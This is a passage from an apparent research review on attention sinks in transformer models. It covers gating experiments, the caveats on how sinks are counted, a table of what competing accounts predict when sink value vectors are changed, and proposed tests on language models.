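The gate removed the no-op sinks, as the hypothesis predicts, but broadcast sinks became about forty times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that making suppression explicit moves shared computation into broadcast sinks. The pathway with its penalty then takes over much of that computation.

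The drop in no-op sinks is fragile. The ordinary model averaged only one no-op sink per four images across the 368 heads counted. Under a stricter rule, in which every position must attend to the sink, it averaged at most 0.02 per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. The rise in broadcast sinks held at every threshold tested. Each variant was a single model, stopped halfway through its planned learning-rate schedule, and the two models with the pathway also started from a different initialization.

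The increase in broadcast sinks may also come from how they are counted. The count classifies a sink by the length of its value vector and ignores the gate, so a head that attends to a token with an ordinary value while its gate is closed would count as a broadcast sink even though it writes nothing. Gating could make such cases more common, because training has less reason to shrink the sink's value once a gate can silence the head. Measuring the head's output after the gate would show whether this is happening. In language models, gates of this kind have reduced attention to the first token to a few percent, so the rise in broadcast sinks may be specific to image models or to this training setup.

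### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the sink's value vector changes and the attention weights stay fixed:

| Account | Set to zero | Set to the head's average over many texts | Replaced with an ordinary token's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Little change | Little change | Damage |
| Bias | Damage | Little change | Damage |
| Tagging | Damage, because the groups lose their tags | Damage if tags differ between groups or texts | Damage, because tokens get the wrong tag |
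| Rescaling | Little change | Little change | Damage |
| Over-mixing | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Over-mixing is about where attention goes, so it predicts damage when attention moves from the sink to other tokens. Rescaling and the no-op hypothesis make the same predictions here, and only training experiments could distinguish between them.

Zeroing the sink token's value vector in language models has had mixed results. When Fu and colleagues zeroed it only in heads that attend strongly to the first token, it did no harm, as the no-op and rescaling accounts predict. Zeroing it in every head did cause damage, which is consistent with the value acting as a bias or a tag, or with early heads reading the first word.

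The average test would distinguish a bias from text-specific content, but Sun and colleagues and Owen and colleagues applied it to the enormous activations, not the value vector. These activations dominate the sink's input after normalization, so fixing them should also fix most of the value. Because fixing them was harmless, these sinks probably carry little about the particular text. The result is weaker evidence against tagging, because Owen and colleagues used separate averages for first and later tokens, which would preserve a tag distinguishing these two kinds of sink.

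No one appears to have run the ordinary-value test directly on a language model. In the closest experiment, Gu and colleagues trained models with a spare key that had fixed value vectors of increasing norm, and the sink moved back to the first token as the norm grew. Running the test on a trained language model would mean zeroing, averaging and replacing the sink's value in the same heads while holding the attention weights fixed. The first few layers would need to be tested separately, since the first token's value there may still depend on which word it is.
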